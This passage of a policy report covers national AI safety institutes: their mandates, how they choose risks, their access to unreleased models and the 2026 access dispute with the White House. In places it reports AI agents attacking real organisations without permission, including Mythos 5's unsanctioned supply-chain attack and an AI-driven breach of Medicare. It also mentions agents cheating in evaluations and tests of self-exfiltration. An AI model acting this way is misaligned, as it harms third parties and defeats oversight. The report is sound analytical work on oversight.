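The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet carried out the other inquiry. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI had notified the government too late and in the wrong way. It also criticised the government's procedures, which worked for deliberate attacks but had not been designed for an AI agent that broke in without a human attacker behind it. The review recommended that the government consider requiring companies to report safety incidents by a deadline.

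Albanese's government accepted all the recommendations and on 10 November announced a new AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalise companies that break compulsory safety and security rules, fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly, or refuse independent checks of their models by the AI Safety Institute. Ministers are also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm.

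Under this plan the institute would still have no powers of its own, but the regulator could penalise a company that refused it access. That would be a large change for a body that began the year as a purely advisory branch. The government set the institute's budget before it planned to give the institute this job, and assessing every frontier model on the Australian market would take far more people than A$7.5 million a year can pay for. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified testers would come from.

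So far the government has only announced the plan, and it has not said how large the penalties would be. The parliamentary committee's final report also recommended an AI safety regulator, but Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* noted on 24 November that none of the report's more than 40 recommendations was law.

### The bodies side by side

| Body | Founding instrument | Host | Published money or staff | Power to demand information or models |
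|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AISI | Command paper, 2023 | Cabinet Office | £66m a year | None |
| United States: CAISSI | Commerce Department announcement, 2023 | NIST | Up to $10m for 2026 | None |
| European Union: AI Office | Commission decision, 2024; powers from the AI Act | European Commission | €46.5m to start; over 125 staff in 2025 | Yes, with fines |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Government launch, 2024; AI Basic Act since 2026 | Government research laboratory | About 30 staff planned at launch | None; the science ministry has some |
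| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Government decision, 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear in 2024 | None |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | Government designation, 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$50m grant in 2022 | None |
| France: INESIA | Government announcement, 2025 | Defence secretariat and economy ministry | Draws on four members' staff | None; the EU AI Office has it |
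| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | Government announcement, 2025 | Electronics and IT ministry | Part of the IndiaAI Mission | None |
| China: CnAISDA | Formed by member institutions, 2025 | Network of universities and laboratories | Unclear | None; the internet regulator assesses models |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Government launch, 2024 | Industry department | C$50m over five years | None |
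| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Ministers' announcement, 2025 | Industry department | A$29.8m over four years | None; planned regulator could penalise refusals |

### Which differences matter

The most important part of an institute's mandate is the power to compel companies to give it access to their models. Without that power, an institute sees only what companies choose to share, and a company has most reason to refuse when the results might embarrass it. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

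Outside the EU, the people who test models and the officials who can compel companies mostly work for different organisations. South Korea divides the work between an institute and a ministry, and Australia plans to use an institute and a regulator. This can work if the regulator asks for the right tests and the testers pass on what they find. China's example is less encouraging, since its regulator can hold back a model but mostly checks for things other than the catastrophic risks that worry Chinese experts.

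Being close to developers can partly make up for a lack of legal power. American officials can call the heads of most leading AI companies, who have many other reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. Google DeepMind is based in Britain, but AISI has also earned access through the quality of its staff. Some companies told the Centre for Future Generations in 2024 that they cooperated with AISI because its work was the best, not because it was first. This suggests that a country can attract cooperation by hiring well, though the evidence is anecdotal and companies have an interest in flattering a government that tests them.

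Australia has no large frontier developers and, so far, no large team of testers. PM&C therefore recommended encouraging AI companies to train models and do research in the country, to "maximise leverage" over them. The parliamentary committee's proposal would use that leverage by making early access a condition of training there, but a company could avoid the condition by training elsewhere. The planned standards would be harder to avoid because they would apply to everyone who sells in Australia, although Australia is a much smaller market than the EU.

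Publication matters most when an institute cannot compel companies to act. If a company ignores a serious problem found by AISI or the Canadian institute, publishing the result is one of the few ways to put pressure on the company. The EU AI Office, by contrast, can use a confidential finding to demand changes. Yet the institutes without such powers have mostly kept control over what they publish. Ayres and Charlton promised that Australia's institute would operate transparently and publish research, but the Department of Industry, Science and Resources planned to send most of the institute's insights to businesses and the public through another body, the National AI Centre, whose job includes helping companies adopt AI.

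Legal permanence has mattered less than one might expect. South Korea's minister could stop running the country's institute without repealing any law, while AISI has outlasted the department it belonged to. Australia's government proposed a much larger role for its institute within a year of announcing it, without first having to change any statute. No country yet has laws that together define a specialist testing institute's tasks, give it access to models and require it to publish.

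Founding an institute is also easier than evaluating AI systems or checking whether companies comply with the rules. The World Internet Conference compared 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026, and found that most were better prepared in their institutions than in either of these tasks. Fewer than 30 percent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The study could not count confidential testing, so it may underrate countries such as Britain. But the Medicare breach fits its findings on incidents, because Australia had an institute and still nobody told the government about the breach for three months.

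## How institutes choose which risks and models to study

An institute's mandate usually leaves most of the choice open. "Serious risks to national security" could cover dozens of dangers, and in February 2024 AISI had about two dozen researchers to study them. Ministers have ordered some of the work, and the security services have shaped the agenda with what they know about real attackers. Scientists at the institutes have screened risks against their own criteria, and occasionally an accident has changed the plans. AISI has published more about its choices than the other institutes have, so the best evidence of how this works comes from Britain.

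### Ministers and the security services

A minister can tell an institute what to study. When Peter Kyle renamed AISI in February 2025, he told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce told its centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Neither government published a study showing that its choices were right.

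The security services have a less visible influence. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) describes how staff work with the National Cyber Security Centre and other government experts to identify ways AI could help attackers do serious damage. Staff then work out which abilities a model would need in each scenario and build tests for those abilities. The Home Office and the police help to draw up the crime scenarios.

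Suppose officials know that a gang can get into a water company's office computers but lacks the skill to reach the pump controls. The government would learn more from testing whether an AI model could help with that step than from giving the model a general quiz about hacking. The public would probably not learn why AISI chose that test.

The head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, has warned of future AI systems that might evade human control. A member of the House of Lords quoted the warning in a debate that Westminster Brief recorded. It is hard to say whether warnings like this led AISI to study loss of control, because its founders had already listed that risk in 2023.

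### AISI's criteria for choosing risks

AISI took its first list of risks from a 2023 government discussion paper, which divided the risks of frontier AI into misuse, effects on society, and autonomous systems. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, narrowed the list in a statement of its approach to evaluations, after talking to companies and academics. For misuse, it chose chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and it added the strength of safeguards as a fourth subject. Each risk had to be "both significant and plausible", and AISI needed staff or a partner who could study it.

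The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) gave some rules of thumb for choosing what to study. Staff looked for the risks with the greatest potential for harm, preferred subjects where government had special expertise, and tried not to duplicate others' work. The institute's May 2025 research agenda added a preference for risks that the most advanced models make much worse.

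Biological weapons fit all of these criteria well. An attack could kill a great many people, the relevant knowledge is often classified, and few outsiders can run the tests. A chatbot that gives bad tax advice will cause harm more often, but a consumer group can test it just as well as a government can. AISI has also studied political persuasion, which fits the criteria less clearly, because nobody knows how much damage a persuasive chatbot could do to an election and universities are capable of studying it.

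AISI has not published how it weighs its criteria against each other, how likely a risk has to be to be studied, or which risks it considered and rejected. In February 2026 an MP asked for the government's assessment of the quality of risk modelling for frontier AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), the written answer to Parliament, described AISI's purpose but gave no assessment.

AISI keeps its test methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results. This is sensible, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to answer them harmlessly. But that argument doesn't apply to AISI's reasons for working on biological weapons before fraud, or on fraud before discrimination. AISI could publish a ranked list of broad risks, with reasons, and reveal very little about its tests.

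### Unexpected events

Staff also change what they study when test results surprise them. Under a pilot scheme that AISI described in October 2024, testers begin with quick automated tests across many subjects. If a result is worrying, they spend another week or two on that subject, with experts probing the model by hand. A large jump in ability can justify several weeks of work.

In 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) unexpectedly found that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had acted against real people and organisations without permission. *Updates on AISI's work*, the index of its blog, shows how quickly this affected its research. On 28 September the institute published a new evaluation of whether models carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people's systems rely on. On 23 October it published an investigation of why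 Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack in the original incident.

Events can also change ministers' priorities. In February 2026, the minister, Narayan, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights just after returning from an AI summit in India, where governments had talked about child safety and violence against women and girls. In that evidence, published as *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Narayan welcomed a shift in international discussions from "super long-term risk" to harms that people were already experiencing.

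Eight months later, Breese (2026) reported in the openDemocracy article *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government instead faced growing calls for a law on frontier AI, after agents had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Breese described British legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harm.

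### The change of focus in February 2025

That dispute was already under way when Kyle renamed AISI on 14 February 2025. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute was also to work more closely with the defence ministry's scientists and the wider national security community. By July, according to UKTN (2025), it was hiring for the team and had divided the work into risk modelling, technical research and interventions.

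In October 2024, AISI reported that its societal impacts team was already looking at whether AI could enable crime. The change gave this work its own team, a partner responsible for the police, and a minister's public backing.

In return, AISI stopped studying bias, which it had researched in 2023. In one experiment, staff invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to recommend careers for them. The model recommended that a teenager interested in French and history become a diplomat 93 percent of the time if the parents were affluent, but only 13 percent of the time if they were less affluent, when it usually suggested becoming a historian. AISI said then that it would expand its studies of AI's effects on society, although it was already turning towards psychological effects.

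The government also ruled out work on freedom of speech, which neither of AISI's 2024 lists of priorities had included. The announcement came the same week that Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. The mention of free speech may have been a signal to Washington, although Kyle did not present it as one.

Critics focused on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from AISI's work. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, was more worried about who would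 examine the data that companies use to train their models. He thought the government might leave decisions about this to the largest internet platforms.

The critics could also quote Rishi Sunak, who promised in 2023 that the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Fortune (2025) asked Ian Hogarth, the chair, why AISI was no longer working on societal risks or loss of control. AISI had not dropped its work on loss of control. A month after the renaming, its *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* described research into how developers might lose control of highly intelligent systems.

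When the UK government announced the new name, Hogarth said the focus had been on security "from the start", implying that little had changed. A year later Narayan, who had not been a minister at the time, told the human rights committee that the name reflected AI's growing importance for national security and had probably helped with recruitment too.

The other reply was that different parts of government were dealing with bias. Kyle pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported projects to reduce discrimination by AI, and to the department's work on checking AI products. The challenge seems to have finished by November 2025, because *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), another parliamentary answer, described it in the past tense. The minister also relied on equality and data protection law, and on sector regulators.

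This second reply is better than the first, but it leaves a gap. An equality regulator can act against an employer whose software rejects women, but it has nothing like AISI's access to unreleased models. If the bias begins in a model that thousands of employers use, the regulator will probably find it one employer at a time. Narayan told the human rights committee that every department was responsible for its own use of AI, but had not seen any single study of the gaps in British AI regulation.

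### What AISI has published since the change

AISI published 72 posts on its blog between March 2025 and the end of October 2026. Sorted by their titles and summaries, they show what it has been willing to talk about:

| Main subject | Posts |
|---|---|
| Loss of control, including misbehaving models and ways to oversee them | 18 |
| Cyberattacks and cyber defence | 9 |
| Safeguards and the security of models | 6 |
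| Influence on people's beliefs and behaviour | 4 |
| Effects on society, including work | 4 |
| Crime, including child sexual abuse material | 3 |
| Chemistry and biology | 2 |
| Bias and discrimination | 0 |
| Testing methods, tools, partnerships and general news | 26 |

Some posts would fit in two rows. The simulated supply-chain attacks count as loss of control here because AISI wanted to know whether the model would attack without permission, but they are also about hacking. Moving a few posts to another row would not change the order much.

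AISI dropped bias, at least as a headline subject, but its public work is still much broader than fraud, hacking and weapons. The four posts on influence cover a study of political persuasion published in *Science*, research on whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, a paper on models that tell users what they want to hear, and a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. Most of this work is only loosely connected to an adversary. The institute and the government's Future of Work Unit also ran a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity at work.

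AISI also continued to work on emotional relationships with chatbots. In May 2025 it planned experiments on AI companions that seek a relationship with the user, to test whether long use makes people easier to manipulate. In its earlier survey of more than a thousand people, most British respondents thought AI should not express emotions.

The government's descriptions of AISI have often been narrower than this. In October 2025 a minister in the Lords, answering a question headed "AI Security Institute", gave cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems as examples of its work. Two months later the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) included human influence, which the minister had not mentioned, among the main subjects of the institute's first public overview of AI progress.

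Counting posts measures publicity rather than effort. Biology and chemistry rank near the bottom of the table even though every British minister mentions them, probably because of secrecy. AISI's published research agenda lists "dual-use science", meaning science with both beneficial and harmful uses, as one of six subjects but gives no details of the work. AISI could have a large team working on biological weapons and publish almost nothing about it.

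### How the EU code identifies risks

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out a procedure for finding risks. The code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers carry out the procedure and report to the EU AI Office, which supervises them.

A developer that signs the code must always examine four "specified systemic risks":

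- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

The company also has to look for other risks. Its staff start by listing possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's prompts range from discrimination and privacy to the environment, animal welfare and the concentration of power. Staff must consider past incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific panel. They must also consider any information from the International Network of institutes that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose.

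Staff then decide which of these risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products that other businesses build on the model. The case is stronger if, for example, the harm would happen quickly, set off other harms or be hard to reverse. For each systemic risk, the developer writes scenarios of how it might happen and then evaluates the model against them.

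AISI's experiment with career advice shows how the procedure can exclude a real harm. If millions of teenagers used a biased model, the effect could be large and hard to reverse. But AISI found the bias in models from 2023, so it is not specific to the most advanced ones, and a developer today could reasonably leave it off the list. A developer would be more likely to list the risk of large numbers of AI agents destabilising financial markets.

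The code keeps the list of risks open, which is its main advantage over a fixed set of four. But a developer that identifies a fifth risk has to analyse it and show that it is acceptable before releasing the model, and this extra work makes companies unlikely to search very hard for new risks.

The AI Office can object, but the experts who led the drafting of the code warned that nobody there had the job of monitoring frontier AI development. They recommended a foresight unit to do it.

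CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers have to repeat the procedure before major decisions, such as a significant update to a model already on the market.

### Priorities in the United States and Asia

The American centre has a shorter list. Apart from flaws in rivals' systems, NIST names only cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It does not list loss of control or manipulation by American models, but it gives the three risks only as examples, and the centre has published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations.

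A focus on what is "demonstrable" favours harms that testers can show in an experiment today, such as a model finding a usable flaw in a piece of software. It is much harder to show in advance whether a future model would resist its developer's attempts to change it, and by the time anyone could do so convincingly, it might be late to start the research.

Japan, Singapore and India have focused more on the everyday reliability of AI products. The Japanese institute's evaluation guide covers toxic output, disinformation, fairness and privacy as well as security. Singapore's centre includes the origin of content in its work, and India's institute funds projects on bias, which Britain has stopped studying. These priorities suit countries where most businesses use models that someone else built. A bank in Osaka, for example, can check whether its own chatbot insults customers or leaks their data,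 but it can't do much about whether an American model could help design a pathogen.

| Body and date | Risks named | Bias and discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: AISI, February 2024 | Chemical and biological misuse; cyberattacks; effects on society; autonomous systems; weak safeguards | Studied |
| Britain: AISI, May 2025 | Cyber misuse; dual-use science; criminal misuse; autonomous systems; societal resilience; human influence | Excluded by ministers |
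| European Union: Code of Practice, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; others that developers identify | Developers must consider it |
| United States: CAISSI, late 2026 | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' systems | Not named |
| Japan: evaluation guide, 2024 | Toxic output; disinformation; privacy; security; other aspects of reliability | Included |
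| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | No ranked list; work on testing, safer design and the origin of content | Not a separate area |
| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | No ranked list; projects include deepfake detection | Included |

Cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons appear on every British, European and American list of risks. Governments already have agencies that deal with both, so institutes can report their findings to them. Manipulation has a firmer place on the European list, as one of the four risks that every signatory must examine.

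### Choosing models

AISI wrote in February 2024 that it lacked the capacity to test every model. It chose models by estimating how likely they were to have harmful abilities, based on how much computing power the developer had used for training and how accessible the model would be. By October it was concentrating on models that would probably match or beat the best existing ones at general tasks.

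Training compute is a convenient guide to which models to study because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and testers can learn how much was used before they see the model. AISI admitted that it could miss dangerous systems by relying on compute. A fairly small model that designs proteins might be more useful to someone making a weapon than a much larger chatbot. In October 2026 AISI published work on open-weight protein models, so it no longer looks only at general-purpose systems.

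Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to a model's risks, because users can get more out of a model by letting it work for longer. In the summer of 2026, AISI reported that raising the compute limit during a test changed which tasks AI agents could solve. A model trained with little compute may therefore be more dangerous than its training suggests if someone is willing to pay to run it for longer.

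A model can also change after release. In 2024 AISI suggested that testers should retest a model when its developer connects it to new tools, or when outsiders discover a better way to use it. AISI called this more sophisticated than its own approach at the time.

Kyle's instruction to test models "open or closed" brought more open-weight and foreign models into AISI's work. During 2026 it compared the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed ones, and assessed a third, Kimi K3, jointly with the American centre. Testing open-weight models is easy to justify, since attackers can use them without a company monitoring them. It also helps AISI interpret its other results. AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, so a government has roughly that long to prepare after a closed model shows a new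 ability.

The American centre chooses some models by country of origin. Its instructions single out "adversary" systems, and it assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 after its release in June 2026. Choosing by origin makes sense for finding backdoors or measuring competition with China. For most other dangers, a model's origin matters less, because a criminal can misuse an American model just as easily.

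The EU uses a legal threshold to make the first selection of models. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Officials therefore don't have to defend each choice, and a company can't keep a model off the list by refusing to cooperate. But the threshold goes out of date quickly. The chairs who drafted the code expected it to cover between five and 15 companies, and in 2025 they cited estimates that hundreds of models would cross the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or to take a model's abilities into account.

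The code lets developers do less for models that resemble ones they have already assessed. A model qualifies for this exception on a given risk if it raises no materially different risk scenario, scores no higher than the earlier model on relevant tests, and has no known differences that would make it more dangerous. The developer can then release it without an outside evaluation of that risk.

### Whether institutes study what they can measure

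Critics of testing often suspect that institutes choose risks that are easy to measure. There is some evidence for this. AISI's 2024 criteria included whether it had the skills to study a risk, the Americans want risks to be demonstrable, and the EU code requires measurable thresholds for the four specified risks. Cyberattacks are especially easy to measure because testers can hide a piece of text, called a flag, in a computer system and let a program check whether the model found it. By May 2025 AISI had built more than 80 automated cyber evaluations.

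But ease of measurement does not explain all of AISI's choices. Ministers ended its work on bias for political reasons, even though its career experiment had produced a clear number. AISI also publishes more about loss of control than about any other risk, although nobody can measure it directly. That focus has more to do with how severe AISI's staff think the risk could be.

Ease of measurement has more influence over which part of a risk the institutes study. For example, some people fear that a model might copy itself across the internet and escape its developer's control. AISI broke this risk down into smaller abilities, such as secretly copying a model's parameters out of a secure system, and built 50 tasks to test them. The tasks are informative, but a model could do well on all of them and never try to escape. AISI planned separate research into whether models are inclined to try,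 and expected to need new methods to study rare behaviour.

Harms that come from many people using many models are the most likely to go unstudied, because testers cannot find them by examining one model in a laboratory. In 2025, AISI's societal resilience team set out to track some of these harms, including overreliance on AI and labour market disruption, through interviews, field observation and data on how people use AI. The EU code lists concentration of power as a risk to consider, but neither AISI's published agenda nor the American centre's list includes it.

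## How institutes get access to unreleased models

Only the developer can give an institute access to a closed model before release. AISI and its American counterpart have no power to demand the model, so they have to ask. The developer decides how much of the model they see and for how long, which limits what they can conclude.

### What each level of access reveals

At the lowest level of access, testers use the same interface as customers. They can find out what help a member of the public could get and whether particular tricks get past the safeguards. But if the model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, they can't tell whether it could do so without the safeguards. The company's filters may also block their questions, or its staff may suspend their accounts for asking.

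Testers want a version with fewer safeguards because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model in two configurations. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is more permissive in those fields, and Anthropic gives direct access only to vetted people and organisations. Someone who tested only Fable might conclude that the model was poor at hacking, when Anthropic's own tests found that it had the strongest cyber abilities of any model the company had released. Testing both would show how much difference the safeguards make. Even a permissive version may refuse some requests, so measuring the model's full ability requires a version with no safeguards.

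Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide some or all of it from customers. Testers who can read all of it can better tell whether a model failed a task through lack of knowledge, by mistake or on purpose. Sometimes the reasoning includes a suspicion that the task is a test. Because the written reasoning is an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer, signs of a problem in it are stronger evidence than the absence of such signs.

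Testers can learn things from internal documents that they could not find out by questioning the model, such as what data the company trained it on, how earlier versions behaved and how closely staff monitor its use. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that its new model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A reader of the system card mostly has to trust the company on this, but an outsider with the full test results could see how close the decision was.

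Testers who have the weights can study the model's internal workings and retrain it to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards. They can also run it on government computers, where the company cannot see their questions. Companies have good reason not to share the weights, because every extra copy is another target for thieves. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) quotes Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, warning that AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. As a compromise, a company can keep the weights and let testers retrain the model on its machines, though it can then watch them work.

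Good access is of little use without enough time to test the model. AISI's staff may need several weeks to follow up a worrying result. If a company hands over a model five days before launch, staff can run only quick automated tests. If the company shares the model much earlier, it may still be making changes, so staff may test a version that nobody will use.

### The voluntary agreements

The American institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that the institute would receive "major new models" from each company before and after release, and would do research with them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described these memoranda of understanding as not legally binding.

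Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) cites a spokesperson as saying that the two earlier agreements continued under updated memoranda. The centre had renegotiated them to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan, so the terms of access can change with government policy.

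The companies "frequently" provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other parts of government may take part in the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

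The agreements seem to leave companies a good deal of discretion. A company that frequently removes the safeguards can decline to do so for a particular model. It can also dispute which new models are "major". NIST announced no minimum testing period, and it described the aim as voluntary improvements to products. Its announcement doesn't commit companies to fixing flaws or delaying releases.

AISI also depends on voluntary cooperation, and has had access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. This helps to explain why companies cooperate, since most would prefer to learn about a flaw from AISI before a criminal finds it.

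### The White House request of September 2026

The US government was restricting who could use American models before it intervened in AISI's testing. In June 2026 it temporarily stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

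Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Anthropic announced that only some American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to include foreign partners as quickly as possible. The same week, AISI tested OpenAI's new Astra model, whose cyber abilities OpenAI rated "critical".

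Researchers at METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the new Anthropic model, and their findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that it posed a low risk of speeding up AI research. AISI's staff could presumably use Fable 5.1 once it was on general release, but they did not have the more permissive version, from which they would have learned most about its abilities in biology and hacking.

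The Financial Times had reported the omission by 9 September. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that people in Britain also worried that only Washington would review frontier AI in future. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working closely with companies, "including Anthropic".

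On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, repeated Politico's account that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and added that a British official had confirmed the story. The companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering these models.

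A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official also argued that the United States should go first "because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. President Trump objected more broadly that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

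The security argument is reasonable for a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Its testers may discover weaknesses in programs that governments and banks use around the world, and the US government would prefer to fix its own systems before anyone else hears about them. But Britain uses much of the same software, so a delay could leave British systems exposed for longer. The argument about nationality is weaker, because it would also apply to a model that posed no security risk.

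OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment on the request. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model.

It is unclear whether the reported request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Kommersant and Butcher both say the company was responding to it, but Anthropic launched the model more than three weeks before Politico reported the request. The official's remark about an existing policy and Anthropic's mention of coordination suggest that the US government had already made its wishes known. AISI tested Astra in the same week, which fits this explanation only if American officials had finished with that model first or had not yet applied the policy to OpenAI.

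The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give AISI early access without going against the White House, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Reuters interpreted the change as a softening of the American stance on international AI safety work. Two days earlier, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

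Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal and credited a recent summit involving King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But when asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

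Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that access returned after 17 days, the time between the first press reports of the request and the first reports of its reversal. AISI's difficulties lasted longer, since 40 days passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the news that the White House had changed its mind.

### How dependence on goodwill affects testing

Anthropic's goodwill was probably not the main problem in September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on governments to "pace the frontier". The company may have wanted outside testing but been unwilling to defy a government that had restricted its exports three months earlier. AISI therefore needs the goodwill of both the developers and the White House.

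Even when Washington does not intervene, a developer can weaken a test by controlling its timing and scope. If a company offered AISI three days with a version of its model that had all its safeguards on, AISI would learn little, but still more than if it refused. If AISI accepted, the company could truthfully tell customers that a government institute had tested the model, and few of them would ask which version it tested or for how long.

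An institute may also worry that a company it criticises will not invite it back. Even if the company makes no threat, a manager at the institute might soften a paragraph or delay a report until the next model has arrived.

AISI's publications show little sign of this. It published its evaluation of unsanctioned supply-chain attacks after the press reported the White House request but before the request was reversed. It published an unflattering investigation of Anthropic's Mythos 5 less than two weeks after regaining access, even though it wanted to test the company's next models. But outsiders cannot know whether it has toned down or withheld other findings.

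### Whether compulsory access would be better

Voluntary access may be faster and deeper than any access a law could require. Britain and the United States started testing without waiting for legislation. The American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations three months before the EU's power to demand access became enforceable. Companies have also given it access to models without safeguards, and NIST wrote that it had drafted the agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. A law that listed the kinds of access would need amending whenever testers thought of a new one.

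Developers may also be more open with a tester they have invited. A developer that wants help might mention a strange result that the tester didn't know to ask about. If it faced fines, it might send every question to its lawyers and hand over only what the law required.

This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Governments have had too little experience with compulsory access to compare it fairly with voluntary access. The American figure of 40 evaluations does not show how thorough they were, and NIST did not say how many took place before release or with the safeguards off. Voluntary access is also not entirely free of pressure, since some companies may cooperate partly to avoid a future law.

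A government could also combine legal and voluntary access. A law could guarantee testers a minimum period and a version of the model without safeguards, and companies could still offer more. This would help most in ordinary cases, where a company sells a model in Britain but gives AISI too little time or the wrong version.

However, a British law might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had offered the model only to American organisations, so a law that applied to models on the British market might not have covered it. A broader law could have forced Anthropic to disobey either the British or the American government.

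Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that AISI help British testing companies become trusted suppliers, and do more research on problems such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. Foreign governments would find it harder to interrupt this work, but ministers would not learn from it what the next American model can do. They would not learn this from tests of open-weight models either, because those models lag some months behind the best closed ones.

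## How tests produce evidence and what can make it misleading

Once an institute has access to a model, its staff must turn a broad worry, such as criminals using AI to break into companies, into something they can measure. AISI's cyber tests from 2026 are the best-documented example. In April the strongest model took over a weakly defended practice network in some of its attempts. By December two models could take over a much harder network in every attempt they completed.

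### From a threat to a reported result

In many of AISI's cyber evaluations, a model has to find a hidden flag. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But these tasks test one skill at a time. A criminal who wants to take over a company's network has to chain dozens of steps across several computers, and could fail at any step.

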